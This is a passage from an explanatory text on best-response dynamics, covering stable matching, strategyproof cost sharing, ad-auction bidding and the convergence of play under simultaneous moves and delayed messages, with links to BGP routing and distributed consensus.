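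The second case is a *correlated market*, in which every possible pair has a different value and each participant prefers pairs with higher values. Computers might rank each other this way if each wanted the fastest connection. A preference cycle is again impossible, because the value would have to rise with every step around the ring.

Suppose the pairs of four students have these values:

| Pair | Value |
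|---|---|
| Ben and Cal | 6 |
| Ana and Ben | 5 |
| Cal and Dee | 4 |
| Ana and Cal | 3 |
| Ben and Dee | 2 |
| Ana and Dee | 1 |

A search that starts with Dee goes to Cal, then to Ben, then back to Cal. Ben and Cal are therefore each other's favourites and settle first, which leaves Ana and Dee with each other. If Ben, Cal and Dee all start by proposing to Ana, while Ana proposes to Dee, simultaneous moves lead to this pairing in two rounds:

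| Round | Ana proposes to | Ben proposes to | Cal proposes to | Dee proposes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Dee | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| 1 | Ben | Cal | Ben | Cal |
| 2 | Dee | Cal | Ben | Ana |

Ana and Dee both end up with their last choice, but neither can get a better match. If Ana kept proposing to Ben, Ben would still prefer Cal, and Ana would get 0.

The intern market becomes a correlated market if the value of a pair depends first on the intern's exam result and then, among pairs with the same intern, on how much that intern likes the hospital. *Uncoordinated Two-Sided Matching Markets* reports that roommate problems without preference cycles are exactly the correlated ones, and credits Lebedev and colleagues with showing that best responses can't cycle in these problems. By the 2011 theorem, simultaneous moves can't cause a cycle either, and nobody gains by disobeying.

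### What a preference cycle does

Now give the four students these rankings:

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
| Ben | Cal | Ana | Dee |
| Cal | Ana | Ben | Dee |

Ana, Ben and Cal form a preference cycle, and no pairing is stable, whatever Dee's ranking. If Ana shares with Dee, then Ben shares with Cal. Cal would rather share with Ana, and Ana would rather share with anyone than Dee, so Ana and Cal would both leave their roommates. The same happens if Dee shares with Ben or Cal, because one of the other two always ranks Dee's roommate first.

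The proposal game still has equilibria. If Ana proposes to Ben, Ben to Cal and Cal to Ana, each has made the only proposal to their favourite that could succeed, so none of them wants to change. But nobody has proposed to the person who proposed to them, so these proposals don't form a pairing. Reversing all three proposals gives a second equilibrium. Without the no-cycle condition, the players can therefore settle on proposals that don't solve the original problem.

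Gale and Shapley proved that a two-sided market always has a stable pairing, but it can have more than one when preferences form a cycle. For example, if two interns prefer different hospitals and each hospital prefers the intern who ranks it second, one stable pairing gives both interns their first choice and another gives both hospitals theirs. Elimination can't rule out either pairing. A stable pairing would exist without the common exam ranking, but the ranking ensures that there is only one.

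Some cycles are harmless, as with dispute wheels in routing. If Ana, Ben and Cal each had a mutual first choice outside the cycle, all three would settle in the first round and their lower preferences would never matter.

### Splitting a bill

In a cost-sharing problem, the cost of providing a service, such as a network connection, depends on which potential users get it. Only the users themselves know how much the service is worth to them. *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) compares ways to choose who gets the service and divide the cost among them. A method is strategyproof if reporting your true value is best whatever the others report. Costs are submodular if adding a user to a group never costs more than adding the same user to a smaller group within it.

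The standard rule first assumes that it will serve everyone and calculates the shares. It removes anyone whose share exceeds the amount they have offered to pay, recalculates the shares for the rest, and repeats until everyone left can afford theirs. Let $\xi_i(S)$ be user $i$'s share when the rule serves the group $S$. The condition that makes this work is that a user's share never rises when others join:

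$$\xi_i(T) \leq \xi_i(S) \quad \text{whenever } S \text{ is part of } T \text{ and } i \text{ is in } S.$$

Economists call this *cross-monotonicity*. For example, suppose a connection costs 24 however many people use it, and the users split the cost equally. Four people value it at 18, 14, 7 and 4.

| Users still included | Share | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 14, 7, 4 | 6 | the user with value 4 |
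| 18, 14, 7 | 8 | the user with value 7 |
| 18, 14 | 12 | nobody |

The obvious game gives each user two strategies, "in" and "out". Elimination follows the table at first. The user with value 4 discards "in" because the share is never below 6, and then the user with value 7 discards it because the share is now at least 8. Elimination stops there because each of the last two users wants to be in if the other is, but neither would pay 24 alone. This leaves a coordination game with two equilibria, one with both users in and one with both out, so the full game is not NBR-solvable.

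If everyone starts "in", best-responding still reaches the right group under every schedule. As users leave, cost shares can only rise, so those who have left don't want to return. But this guarantee is weaker than the 2011 theorem's because it covers only one starting profile. For example, if a fault resets the last two users to "out", they both stay out.

A game that does meet the conditions asks each user for the highest share they would accept and applies the removal rule to these offers. Take any user $i$ and hold the others' offers fixed. Let $S^*$ be the group the rule would serve if $i$ were willing to pay anything, and let $p = \xi_i(S^*)$. If $i$ offers at least $p$, the rule serves $S^*$ and $i$ pays $p$. If $i$ offers less, any group containing $i$ that the rule could serve would be a subset of $S^*$, so by cross-monotonicity $i$'s share would be at least $p$. That exceeds $i$'s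 offer, so the rule leaves $i$ out.

Each user therefore faces a price that their own offer can't change, so offering exactly what the service is worth to them is always a best response, though usually not the only one. If each user breaks ties in favor of this true value, every other offer is a never-best-response in the wider sense. Users can discard these offers in any order, and all of them reach their true values in the first round. The outcome is clear because, in each user's own sequence, the others can settle on their true values first. The user then faces a known price and can't do better than offering their true value.

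This argument depends on cross-monotonicity, which a careless cost-sharing rule can violate. Suppose a cable to Ana and Ben costs 12 whether it serves one or both, and extending it to Cal costs 48 more. Ana and Ben value the service at 14 each, and Cal values it at 15. If everyone served pays an equal share of the total, the first share is 60/3 = 20. All three honest offers are below 20, so the rule serves nobody. If Ana offers 25 instead, the other two drop out and she pays 12 for a service she values at 14, gaining 2.

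Lying is profitable because the equal split raised Ana's share when Cal joined. Suppose instead that Cal alone pays for the extension and the included users split only the first 12 equally. Ana's share is then 4 if all three are included, 6 if only Ben joins her and 12 if she is alone, so it never rises as others join. Cal drops out, and Ana and Ben pay 6 each without needing to exaggerate.

The in-or-out game would also be solvable if users were put in a fixed order and each paid only what they add to the cost of serving those ahead of them. The first user's choice would then depend on nobody else, the second's only on the first's, and so on, much as in strict priority. But this can be a poor way to share a cost. In the example with the 24-unit connection, the first user would have to pay the full 24 and would refuse. Each later user would then face the same charge and also refuse, so nobody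 would get a connection that is worth 43 to the four of them together.

The removal rule does better, since it serves the users with values 18 and 14. But leaving out the other two is also wasteful, because they value the service at 11 in total and serving them would add nothing to the cost. Moulin and Shenker study this trade-off by comparing two kinds of strategyproof rules. The first kind covers the cost exactly but may leave out users who should be served. The second serves the most valuable group but may not collect enough to pay for it.

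## Auctions in which bidders keep revising their bids

In the last cost-sharing game, no user's offer could change the price that user faced, so an honest offer was always a best response. The second-price auction has the same property. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding what the item is worth to you is always a best response. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it wants to bid just enough to win, and that amount depends on the other bids.

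Bidders who can keep revising their bids can respond to each other's bids instead of guessing them. Suppose Ana values a painting at 10 and Ben values it at 5. Bids are whole numbers, and Ana wins ties. If Ben bids less than 10, Ana's best response is to match his bid. If Ana bids less than 4, Ben's best response is to bid one more than she does. When a bidder can't gain by winning, many bids are equally good, and the rule for choosing among them picks the bidder's true value.

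Elimination solves this game from the bottom up. Ben discards 0, because his best response to 0 is 1, and he discards everything above 5. Ana then only has to match bids from 1 to 5, so she discards the rest. Her lowest remaining bid is now 1, so Ben needs at least 2 to outbid her. He discards 1, and then Ana does too. This continues until both bid 5, and Ana wins at a price of 5, as in a second-price auction. The process resembles an English auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left.

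However, the game does not have a clear outcome. Ben could drop his bid to 0, wait for Ana to follow, then bid 1 and hold the painting at that price until her next turn. If these temporary leads counted, he would gain by keeping the bids changing forever. He can't gain if the auction sells the painting only once the bids have settled, because Ana matches any bid up to 10. Ana can't win for less than 5 either, because Ben would outbid her.

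### The VCG outcome

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to several items. It allocates the items to maximize their total value to the bidders, and each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders. With one item, that loss is the second-highest value. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, which makes VCG the usual benchmark for other auctions.

In *Best-response auctions*, Nisan and colleagues study the auctions that search engines use for advertising slots and auctions in which each bidder wants only one item. They prove that in both, repeated best-responding is incentive compatible and converges to the VCG outcome, even when the seller uses rules other than VCG. The theorem generalises older results about English auctions.

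### Selling advertising slots

A search engine sells several slots beside its results, and ads in higher slots get more clicks. In the generalized second-price (GSP) auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest gets the next, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid just below its own. Real search engines also weight bids by how relevant the ads are. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, reported that Google and Microsoft used GSP for search ads, while Facebook used VCG.

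Suppose the top slot brings 200 clicks a day and the lower slot brings 100. Three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 4. Under VCG, the first two get the slots in that order. Without advertiser 1, advertiser 2 would gain 100 clicks worth 8 each and advertiser 3 would gain 100 clicks worth 4 each. Advertiser 1 therefore pays 1,200, or 6 per click. Advertiser 2 displaces only advertiser 3, so it pays 400, or 4 per click.

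Honest bidding is not an equilibrium under GSP. If the honest bids are 10, 8 and 4, advertiser 1 pays 8 per click for the top slot and earns 200 × (10 − 8) = 400. By bidding between 4 and 8, it would get the lower slot for 4 per click and earn 100 × (10 − 4) = 600.

### Choosing among equally good bids

Every bid between 4 and 8 gives advertiser 1 the same slot at the same price. But the bid it chooses sets the price for the advertiser one slot above, and can determine whether the auction settles.

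For example, suppose advertisers 1 and 2 always choose the lowest bid that wins the slot they want, in steps of 0.01, while advertiser 3 stays at 4. Advertiser 2 starts in the lower slot with a bid of 4.01, and advertiser 1 takes the top slot with 4.02. Advertiser 2 could get the top slot for 4.02 per click and earn 796 instead of 400, so it bids 4.03. The two outbid each other until the price is about 6, where advertiser 2 earns just as much in the lower slot. Advertiser 2 then drops back to 4.01, advertiser 1 drops to 4.02, and the cycle repeats, so the bids never settle even though every move is a best response.

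High bids carry a different risk. If advertiser 1 bids 8 and advertiser 2 bids 7.99, advertiser 1 prefers to bid just below 7.99 and take the lower slot. Advertiser 2 then gets the top slot but pays almost as much as the slot is worth.

Cary, Das and colleagues (2007), in *On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions*, studied a compromise called *balanced bidding*. An advertiser with value $v$ first picks its best slot $s$, given the others' bids. It then chooses the bid $b$ that would make it indifferent between keeping slot $s$ at the current price $p_s$ and getting the next slot up at a price of $b$:

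$$\theta_s (v - p_s) = \theta_{s-1}(v - b),$$

where $\theta_s$ is the number of clicks that slot $s$ brings. An advertiser that wants the top slot bids halfway between its value and the price. If the three advertisers start from honest bids and take turns, the auction settles after four turns:

| Turn | Who moves | Best slot and price | Bids of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10, 8, 4 |
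| 1 | Advertiser 1 | lower, at 4 | 7, 8, 4 |
| 2 | Advertiser 2 | lower, at 4 | 7, 6, 4 |
| 3 | Advertiser 3 | none | 7, 6, 4 |
| 4 | Advertiser 1 | top, at 6 | 8, 6, 4 |

The final prices are 6 and 4 per click, the same as under VCG. Balanced bidding singles out these prices. If advertisers 1 and 3 bid 8 and 4, any bid between 4 and 7 by advertiser 2 gives a Nash equilibrium, so the price of the top slot could be anywhere in that range.

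Neither advertiser gains by disobeying here. Advertiser 1 earns 200 × 4 = 800 in the final profile. If it held its bid at 5 to avoid paying 6, advertiser 2 would take the top slot, and advertiser 1 would earn 600 in the lower one. If advertiser 2 held its bid at 9 to win the top slot, advertiser 1 would respond with a balanced bid of 7. Advertiser 2 would then pay 7 per click and earn 200 instead of 400.

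### Where elimination stops helping

Cary and colleagues prove that if one randomly chosen advertiser updates at a time, balanced bidding converges to the VCG prices with probability 1, for any number of slots. This is because some order of updates leads from any set of bids to the final bids, and random updating eventually follows such an order.

Convergence depends on when advertisers revise their bids, though. Cary, Das and colleagues report in *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions* that balanced bidding always converges with two slots, but may fail to converge with three or more if all advertisers move at once. Even when they move one at a time, some orders fail to converge. Simultaneous moves do converge if advertisers may target only their current slot or a lower one, although the proven bound on the number of steps doubles with each extra slot. Their later paper, *Convergence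 of Position Auctions under Myopic Best-Response Dynamics* (2014), extends the convergence results to markets in which click rates depend on how consumers search.

An NBR-solvable game would converge under every schedule, so elimination can't explain in general why balanced bidding converges. Balanced bidding also doesn't fit the 2011 definition of a tie-breaking rule, a fixed ordering of a player's strategies. Suppose advertiser 1 bids 8. If the lower slot costs 4, advertiser 2's balanced bid is 6, and if it costs 5, the balanced bid is 6.5. Both bids are best responses in both cases, so no fixed ordering could produce both choices. Ferraioli and Penna list the GSP theorem among the results that the 2011 framework unifies, but reaching the VCG outcome through balanced bidding requires a more flexible rule for choosing bids and some control over the schedule.

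### When each bidder wants one item

How bidders choose among equally good bids also matters when several different items are for sale and each bidder wants only one. Chen and Deng (2011), in *On Nash Dynamics of Matching Market Equilibria*, give an example with two items, X and Y. Buyer 1 values X at 100 and Y at 0. Buyer 2 values X at 5 and Y at 2.

Suppose each buyer bids zero on any item it isn't currently trying to win. When buyer 1 outbids buyer 2 on X, buyer 2 turns to Y and withdraws its bid on X. Buyer 1 then lowers its bid on X to almost nothing, so buyer 2 comes back for X. They bid the price of X up to about 3, where buyer 2 gains as much from Y, and the cycle repeats.

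The remedy is for a buyer to keep its bids *aligned*, so that it would make the same profit on every item it bids on. When buyer 2 gets Y for almost nothing, its profit is about 2, so it also bids about 3 on X, which would give it the same profit. This stops buyer 1 from lowering its bid below 3. The VCG price of X is also 3, because buyer 1's presence leaves buyer 2 with an item worth 2 instead of one worth 5.

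Nisan and colleagues run a separate first-price auction for each item. Chen and Deng instead study a seller who collects all the bids and sets the highest prices at which every buyer would be content with what it gets, if the bids were honest. In this auction, aligned best responses converge from any start, in whatever order the buyers move. If the buyers start from aligned bids, such as honest ones, the final prices are within one bidding step of VCG prices. From other starts, the process can stop at prices far above or below VCG prices. Although the seller charges as much as the bids allow in every round, buyers who start honestly bring the prices down to the lowest competitive level.

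### Many items sold separately

A bidder who wants several items may face a separate second-price auction for each. The honest bid for each item is then no longer obvious. For example, someone who needs only one of two identical tickets, each worth 10 to them, might bid 10 on both, win both, and have to pay for both.

*Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding* (Dütting and Kesselheim, 2016) studies bidders who take turns best-responding in such auctions. The process may take exponentially long to converge, or may never converge. The paper shows that the allocation can still be good as soon as every bidder has updated once, provided bidders bid neither too timidly nor too aggressively.

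Both dangers can arise with a single item, even when every bid is a best response. Suppose one bidder values the item at 100 and another values it at 2. If the first bidder moves first and bids only 1, the second can win the round by bidding 2, even though it values the item less. If the second bidder moves first and bids 1,000, it wins and pays nothing, because the first can't profitably outbid it.

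The strength of the guarantee depends on how bidders value bundles. Under *subadditive* valuations, two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. *Fractionally subadditive* valuations are a smaller class. Each is defined by a collection of price lists, each pricing every item, and a bundle is worth the highest total that any list gives it. For these valuations, Dütting and Kesselheim guarantee at least 1/3 of the highest possible total value from the time everyone has updated onward.

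A simplified argument shows where a constant fraction comes from. Suppose all bids start at zero. On its turn, a bidder picks its most profitable bundle at the current prices and bids on each item according to the list that gives the bundle its value. Its bids add up to the bundle's value, while the previous top bids on those items added up to what it has to pay. The sum of the top bids over all items therefore rises by the bidder's profit. After one round, this sum, $T$, equals the sum of the profits that the bidders expected on their turns.

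Each bidder could instead have picked its bundle from the best possible allocation. Its profit was therefore at least the value of that bundle minus the bundle's price at the time. Prices only rise during this first round, so those bundles cost at most $T$ in total. If $V$ is the highest possible total value, then

$$T \geq V - T, \quad\text{so}\quad T \geq V/2.$$

Nobody bids more than a bundle is worth, so the bidders' total value is at least $T$. Later updates never lower $T$. If bids are already in place at the start, some prices may fall as bidders move to other items, and a similar calculation gives 1/3.

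For general subadditive valuations, a bidder whose bids on each smaller bundle total no more than that bundle's value may end up bidding much less than the value of the full bundle. With $m$ items, the guaranteed fraction falls to a constant divided by $\log m$. Dütting and Kesselheim also prove that the fraction any best-response dynamics can guarantee for this class shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

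### One price for every buyer

*Walrasian Dynamics in Multi-unit Markets* (Brânzei and Filos-Ratsikas, 2017) studies a market in which the starting bids matter even more. A seller has several identical units and charges everyone the same price per unit. Each buyer has a known budget and a private value per unit. The price is *envy-free* if every buyer gets an amount they like best at that price.

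Such a price may leave units unsold. Suppose there are three units and two buyers, each with a budget of 1 and a value of 1.1 per unit. Each buyer wants at least two units at any price up to 0.5, but can afford at most one at any higher price.

If the buyers start with honest bids and revise them one at a time, in any order, best-responding converges under every envy-free pricing rule. Every buyer ends up at least as well off as with honest bids. If they start with other bids, the bidding may cycle. For some pricing rules, convergence takes longer as the increments for bids and prices get smaller. But for a natural class that includes rules for maximising revenue or total value, it takes at most one step per buyer.

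The final total value is below the maximum by at most the largest single budget, but the seller's revenue can fall further short. If a rule earns a fraction $\beta$ of the best possible revenue from honest bids, the final revenue is at least $(\beta - \alpha)/2$ of the best possible, where $\alpha$ measures how much one buyer's budget can affect revenue. In a very competitive market, $\alpha$ is close to zero, so a rule that earned the maximum from honest bids would still earn at least about half of it.

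One rule may also work when the opening bids are dishonest. It sets the lowest envy-free price, and gives a buyer whose value equals that price either as many units as it can afford or none. Brânzei and Filos-Ratsikas prove that bidding under this rule converges from any opening bids when there are two buyers, and conjecture that the same holds for any number.

### Bidding by software

Software now places many bids, and it doesn't always best-respond. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that gradually shift towards bids that would have done well in the past. In a repeated second-price auction with two such agents, the one with the higher value eventually always wins. The other agent then has little reason to bid its true value rather than less, since it loses either way. The price can therefore stay below the second-highest value, and users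 can gain by giving their agents false values. Ben's tie-breaking rule avoids this by making him bid his true value even when he can't win.

When best-responding converges, it can be much faster than learning. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) examines auctions in which each bidder gets a share of a resource in proportion to its bid. In simulations where all bidders used the same rule, best-responding took 6 to 15 iterations to converge, while the learning rules that converged took 19 to 2,361. *Side-by-side first-price auctions with imperfect bidders* (2025) proves that best-responding converges to a unique equilibrium when two bidders act for the same buyer. Neither bidder's best response ever falls when the other's bid rises, so the bids keep moving in one direction until they settle.

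Budgets make convergence harder. Advertising platforms often multiply all of an advertiser's bids by a number between 0 and 1, called a pacing multiplier, so that its budget lasts. The best response is the highest multiplier that keeps spending within the budget. Afiouni and Kroer (2026) report in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* that these best responses can cycle in second-price auctions. Even finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

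They identify a condition that rules out cycles in markets with very many small auctions. Let $S$ be an advertiser's spending, $O$ the rate at which it changes with the logarithm of the advertiser's own multiplier, and $R_k$ the rate at which it changes with the logarithm of rival $k$'s. The condition is

$$O > \sum_k |R_k|.$$

If each of an advertiser's rivals changes its log multiplier by at most some amount, the advertiser's best-response log multiplier changes by less than that amount. Repeated best responses therefore bring different starting multipliers closer together, and the multipliers converge to a unique equilibrium whether or not the advertisers update at the same time.

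The payment rule determines how easily a market meets this condition. Doubling every bid doubles everyone's spending, which implies that $O + \sum_k R_k = S$. In a first-price auction, a higher rival bid can only take items away from the advertiser, so no $R_k$ is positive. Therefore $O = S + \sum_k |R_k|$, and the condition holds whenever the advertiser spends anything. In a second-price auction, a higher rival bid can also raise the price of items that the advertiser still wins, so some $R_k$ can be positive. The condition then holds only if the positive terms add up to less than half of $S$.

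In a model where click rates vary from one ad opportunity to the next, Afiouni and Kroer show that the condition holds when enough comparable advertisers compete for each type of opportunity, regardless of how many advertisers are in the market overall. Pacing is more likely to be unstable where one advertiser wins by a wide margin and much weaker rivals set the price it pays.

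## Simultaneous moves and delayed messages

Several of the auctions above settle when bidders take turns but can fail to settle when they all revise their bids at once. Without a common clock, players may move simultaneously, and they may also learn of moves late and so respond to choices the others have already abandoned.

Researchers study these problems in two models. In the visible-actions model, which Jaggard and colleagues use, any group of players may move at each step, and everyone sees the result before the next step. In the delayed-message model of Engelberg and colleagues, a player who changes strategy sends a message to every other player. Messages can take any length of time, but those from one player to another arrive in the order they were sent. When a message arrives, the recipient updates its record of the others' strategies, best-responds to that record and announces any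 change in its own strategy. Schedules are still fair, which means that everyone keeps getting turns in the first model and every message eventually arrives in the second.

The delayed-message model includes simultaneous moves as a special case, so any game that can fail in the visible-actions model can also fail in the delayed-message model.

### Two equilibria are enough

The main negative result holds even when players can see each other's actions. Suppose that each player's rule depends only on the other players' choices in the last *k* profiles, for some fixed *k*. Jaggard and colleagues prove that if play can come to rest at two or more profiles, then there is a starting point and a fair schedule from which play never settles.

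Best-responding meets both conditions when best responses are unique, because a player's best choice then depends only on what the others are doing now. Its resting points are the pure equilibria. A game with unique best responses and two pure equilibria is therefore not guaranteed to converge under every schedule, regardless of how many players it has or how attractive the equilibria are. Best-responding also meets the conditions when each player breaks ties by a fixed private ordering, provided we count only the equilibria that the tie-breaking leaves in place.

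The proof is simplest when players react only to the current profile. Assume, for contradiction, that play settles under every fair schedule. A profile is *committed* to an equilibrium if every fair schedule from that profile leads there, and *uncommitted* if different schedules lead to different equilibria. In the coordination game, (A, A) is committed to itself, while (A, B) is uncommitted because whoever moves first decides the channel.

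Most of the argument rests on the fact that two committed profiles are committed to the same equilibrium if they differ only in player *i*'s strategy. If *i* moves first, alone, it picks the same strategy in both cases, because its choice depends only on the others' strategies, which are the same. From then on the two profiles are identical.

It follows that an uncommitted profile exists. We can turn one equilibrium into a different one by changing one player's strategy at a time. If every profile along the way were committed, each would be committed to the same equilibrium as the next, so the first and last profiles would be committed to the same equilibrium. This is impossible, because those two profiles are different equilibria and each is committed to itself.

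The harder part is to show that the scheduler can give everyone turns while keeping the profile uncommitted. The claim is that from any uncommitted profile, and for any player *i*, play can continue so that *i* gets a turn and the profile is still uncommitted afterwards. Suppose this is false for some profile and some *i*, so that every turn for *i* in play from that profile produces a committed profile.

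At the next step, the scheduler can let *i* move alone or with any group of others. Adding one more player to the group changes only that player's strategy in the resulting profile, so by the fact above, all of these profiles are committed to the same equilibrium, say *e*.

The scheduler might instead hold *i* back for a step and move only some of the others. The resulting profile differs only in *i*'s strategy from the one reached if *i* had moved with them, which is committed to *e*. If *i* now moves alone, both profiles lead to the same next profile, so that next profile is also committed to *e*. Comparing groups again shows that the same is true whichever players move with *i*. The argument repeats for every further step of waiting, so *i*'s first turn leads to *e* however long the scheduler delays it. Every fair schedule eventually gives *i* a turn and therefore leads to *e*, so the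 original profile was committed after all.

So the scheduler can keep giving each player a turn in succession without play ever reaching a committed profile. Every player then moves infinitely often, but play never settles at an equilibrium, because every equilibrium is a committed profile. This contradicts the assumption that play always settles. For players who remember the last *k* profiles, Jaggard and colleagues treat each block of *k* profiles as one larger profile and apply the same argument.

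### How uneven the schedule has to be

The proof does not establish how long the scheduler must keep a player waiting. Dolev, Erdmann and colleagues (2016), in *Stateless Computation*, show that the wait can be short. In a game with *n* players, unique best responses and two equilibria, play can go on forever without settling under some schedule that gives every player a turn in every *n* − 1 consecutive steps. Players wait longer under a plain rotation, which guarantees each of them a turn only in every *n* consecutive steps.

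A small game shows that the number *n* − 1 is exact. Each player can sound an alarm or stay silent, and it wants to sound its alarm if at least one other player is doing so. Everyone silent is an equilibrium, and so is everyone sounding. Here is a cycle with four players:

| Step | Who moves | Who is sounding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | player 1 |
| 1 | players 1 and 2 | player 2 |
| 2 | players 2 and 3 | player 3 |
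| 3 | players 3 and 4 | player 4 |
| 4 | players 4 and 1 | player 1 |

The player sounding the alarm hears only silence and stops, while the next player hears the alarm and starts. Each player moves twice in a row and then waits two steps, so everyone gets a turn in any three consecutive steps.

If two alarms ever sound together, every player can hear at least one, and all of them end up sounding. To keep exactly one alarm going, the scheduler must let only the sounding player and one silent player move. It cannot do this if every player has to move within a shorter window, so the game then always settles, even though it has two equilibria.

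### What happens without the assumptions

The theorem can fail when a player's choice depends on its own current strategy. The simplest example in Jaggard and colleagues has one player, who always repeats its current strategy. Both of its strategies are resting points, so play never moves. Such a player is indifferent between the two strategies and keeps the current one. In some games, then, breaking ties by keeping the current strategy is safer than using the fixed ordering of the 2011 framework.

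The example for memory has two players, which we can treat as two of the radio devices. Device 2 always copies device 1's channel. Device 1 uses channel B if it has ever seen device 2 switch from A to B, and otherwise uses A. If device 2 ever makes that switch, both devices end up on B permanently. Otherwise, both settle on A. Play therefore always settles, although (A, A) and (B, B) are both resting points.

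Device 1 can do this with a single bit of memory because it can keep the bit forever, whereas a player who sees only the last *k* profiles loses the evidence after *k* steps. The theorem also does not cover rules that learn from the whole of past play. Jaggard and colleagues note in an earlier version of their work that rules designed to minimise regret keep their usual guarantees if every player moves within some fixed number of steps, though these guarantees often concern average play instead of a final profile.

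### The consensus theorem

The proof uses a method from a 1985 result in distributed computing by Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson. They studied *consensus*, in which several processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all agree on a value that one of them started with. They proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages may take any length of time and even one process may crash. They too showed that some starting configuration leaves the outcome undecided, and that a scheduler can keep it undecided.

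The obstacle to consensus is that processes can crash, and a process that has received no message from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is slow. If no process can crash, consensus is easy because one chosen process can wait for everyone's value, pick one and send it to the rest. In the theorem about games, no player crashes, and the obstacle is the simplicity of the players' rule.

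Neither theorem implies the other, as the device with one bit of memory helps to show. If device 1 starts on B and device 2 on A, whichever moves first switches to match the other. Both end on A if device 1 moves first and on B if device 2 does. The starting state doesn't determine the outcome, yet play always settles. In the setting of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, a starting state that leaves the outcome undetermined is enough for some run to go on forever.

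### Routes, circuits and technologies

In Internet routing, the theorem means that BGP can oscillate whenever there are two or more stable routing trees. Rahul Sami, Michael Schapira and Aviv Zohar had already proved this for the case where messages can be delayed. Jaggard and colleagues' result is stronger because BGP can oscillate even if every network sees every change immediately. It also covers proposed extensions of BGP that let a network use several routes at a time.

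In a circuit without a clock, the players are the logic gates. Suppose two inverters, each of which outputs the opposite of what it receives, are connected in a loop. The outputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both stable, so the loop can store a bit. But if both gates start at 0 and always update together, they switch between 0 and 1 forever. By the theorem, every circuit with two stable states for the same input has some timing that prevents it from settling, so no clockless memory element is guaranteed to settle under all timings.

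The theorem also applies to people choosing between two technologies, X and Y. Suppose each person picks X if at least half of their friends use it, and otherwise picks Y. The outcomes where everyone uses X and where everyone uses Y are both stable, so adoption can go back and forth forever in every social network with at least one friendship. In the congestion control application mentioned earlier, the players are the links, and each link chooses how to divide its capacity among the flows.

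### When late news does the damage

Some games settle under every schedule when moves are visible but can run forever when news is late. Here is one with four players, each of whom can be on or off and earns 1 for following its rule and 0 otherwise:

- Player 1 wants to be on only if 2 is off, 3 is on and 4 is off.
- Player 2 wants to be on only if 1 is off, 3 is off and 4 is on.
- Players 3 and 4 each want to be on only if 1 and 2 are both on.

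The only equilibrium is for every player to be off. When actions are visible, players 1 and 2 can never both switch on. Each switches on only while the other is off, and they cannot switch on at the same moment because they need opposite choices from players 3 and 4. If both start on, the first of them to move switches off. Players 3 and 4 then switch off for good, and so do players 1 and 2.

With delays, the following cycle is possible:

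| Step | What happens | Players 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All news is up to date | off, off, on, on |
| 1 | Players 3 and 4 see that 1 and 2 are off, and switch off | off, off, off, off |
| 2 | Player 1 hears about 4 but not yet about 3. Player 2 hears about 3 but not yet about 4. Both switch on | on, on, off, off |
| 3 | Players 3 and 4 hear that 1 and 2 are on, and switch on | on, on, on, on |
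| 4 | Players 1 and 2 hear about each other and switch off, and all remaining news arrives | off, off, on, on |

The players are at the equilibrium after step 1, but they then leave it. Player 1 thinks that player 3 is on and player 4 is off, while player 2 thinks the reverse. Neither combination ever occurred. Players 1 and 2 have each combined messages from different times, even though every message arrives in order and within a few steps.

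### Why elimination survives delays

In an NBR-solvable game, such false combinations do not prevent convergence. Suppose that everyone has been using strategies in $G_k$ for long enough that all older messages have arrived. A player may still respond to a mix of choices that the others made at different times, but each of those choices belongs to $G_k$. Because $G_k$ contains every combination of the surviving strategies, it also contains the false combination, and the convergence proof works as before.

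Nisan and colleagues made this observation in their 2008 paper, but similar reasoning was used earlier in numerical computing, where several processors work on one calculation without waiting for each other. Daggitt and Griffin (2020), in *Dynamic asynchronous iterations*, describe the usual model, in which messages may be late, lost, duplicated or out of order. They measure time in *pseudocycles*. In a pseudocycle, each player first reaches a point after which it uses only information sent since the pseudocycle began, and then moves at least once. One pseudocycle makes at least as much progress as one step in which all players move simultaneously using current information.

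This bounds how long best-responding takes. If every player moves at least once in any three time steps and nobody acts on news more than five time steps old, each elimination step takes at most eight time steps. The four-player chain from the section on elimination then settles within 32 time steps. Lost messages do no harm as long as later ones get through. But if players announce only their changes, losing a final announcement could leave someone with outdated information forever, so a real protocol has to repeat its messages or confirm that they arrived.

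Gurney (2017), in *Asynchronous iterations in ultrametric spaces*, credits the general theorem to Üresin and Dubois. It uses *boxes*, which are sets of profiles that contain every combination of the strategies they allow each player. A process settles under any such timing if there is a chain of shrinking boxes that ends in a box with a single profile, and the process maps each box into the next. An elimination sequence provides such a chain.

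Gurney also states the converse, that a process which always settles must have such boxes. This is easy to see for games with unique best responses if messages sent before the start may still be in transit. If elimination stops while some player still has more than one strategy, every surviving strategy is a best response to some combination of surviving strategies. The scheduler can then deliver old announcements in an order that makes each player play all its surviving strategies, and repeat this with the new announcements. Play never settles, even though each message is used only a limited number of times.

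Leftover messages also matter when the game itself changes. Daggitt and Griffin found a gap in an argument used in several papers about protocols that never switch off, which treats a change of payoffs or players as a fresh start from the old profile. A router that has just left the network may still have messages on their way, and its neighbours will receive them in the new game. The usual model cannot represent a message from somebody who is no longer taking part. Daggitt and Griffin therefore use a model in which the participants and the rule may change, and prove conditions under which the process still recovers if each quiet period lasts long enough.

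### When elimination is the whole story

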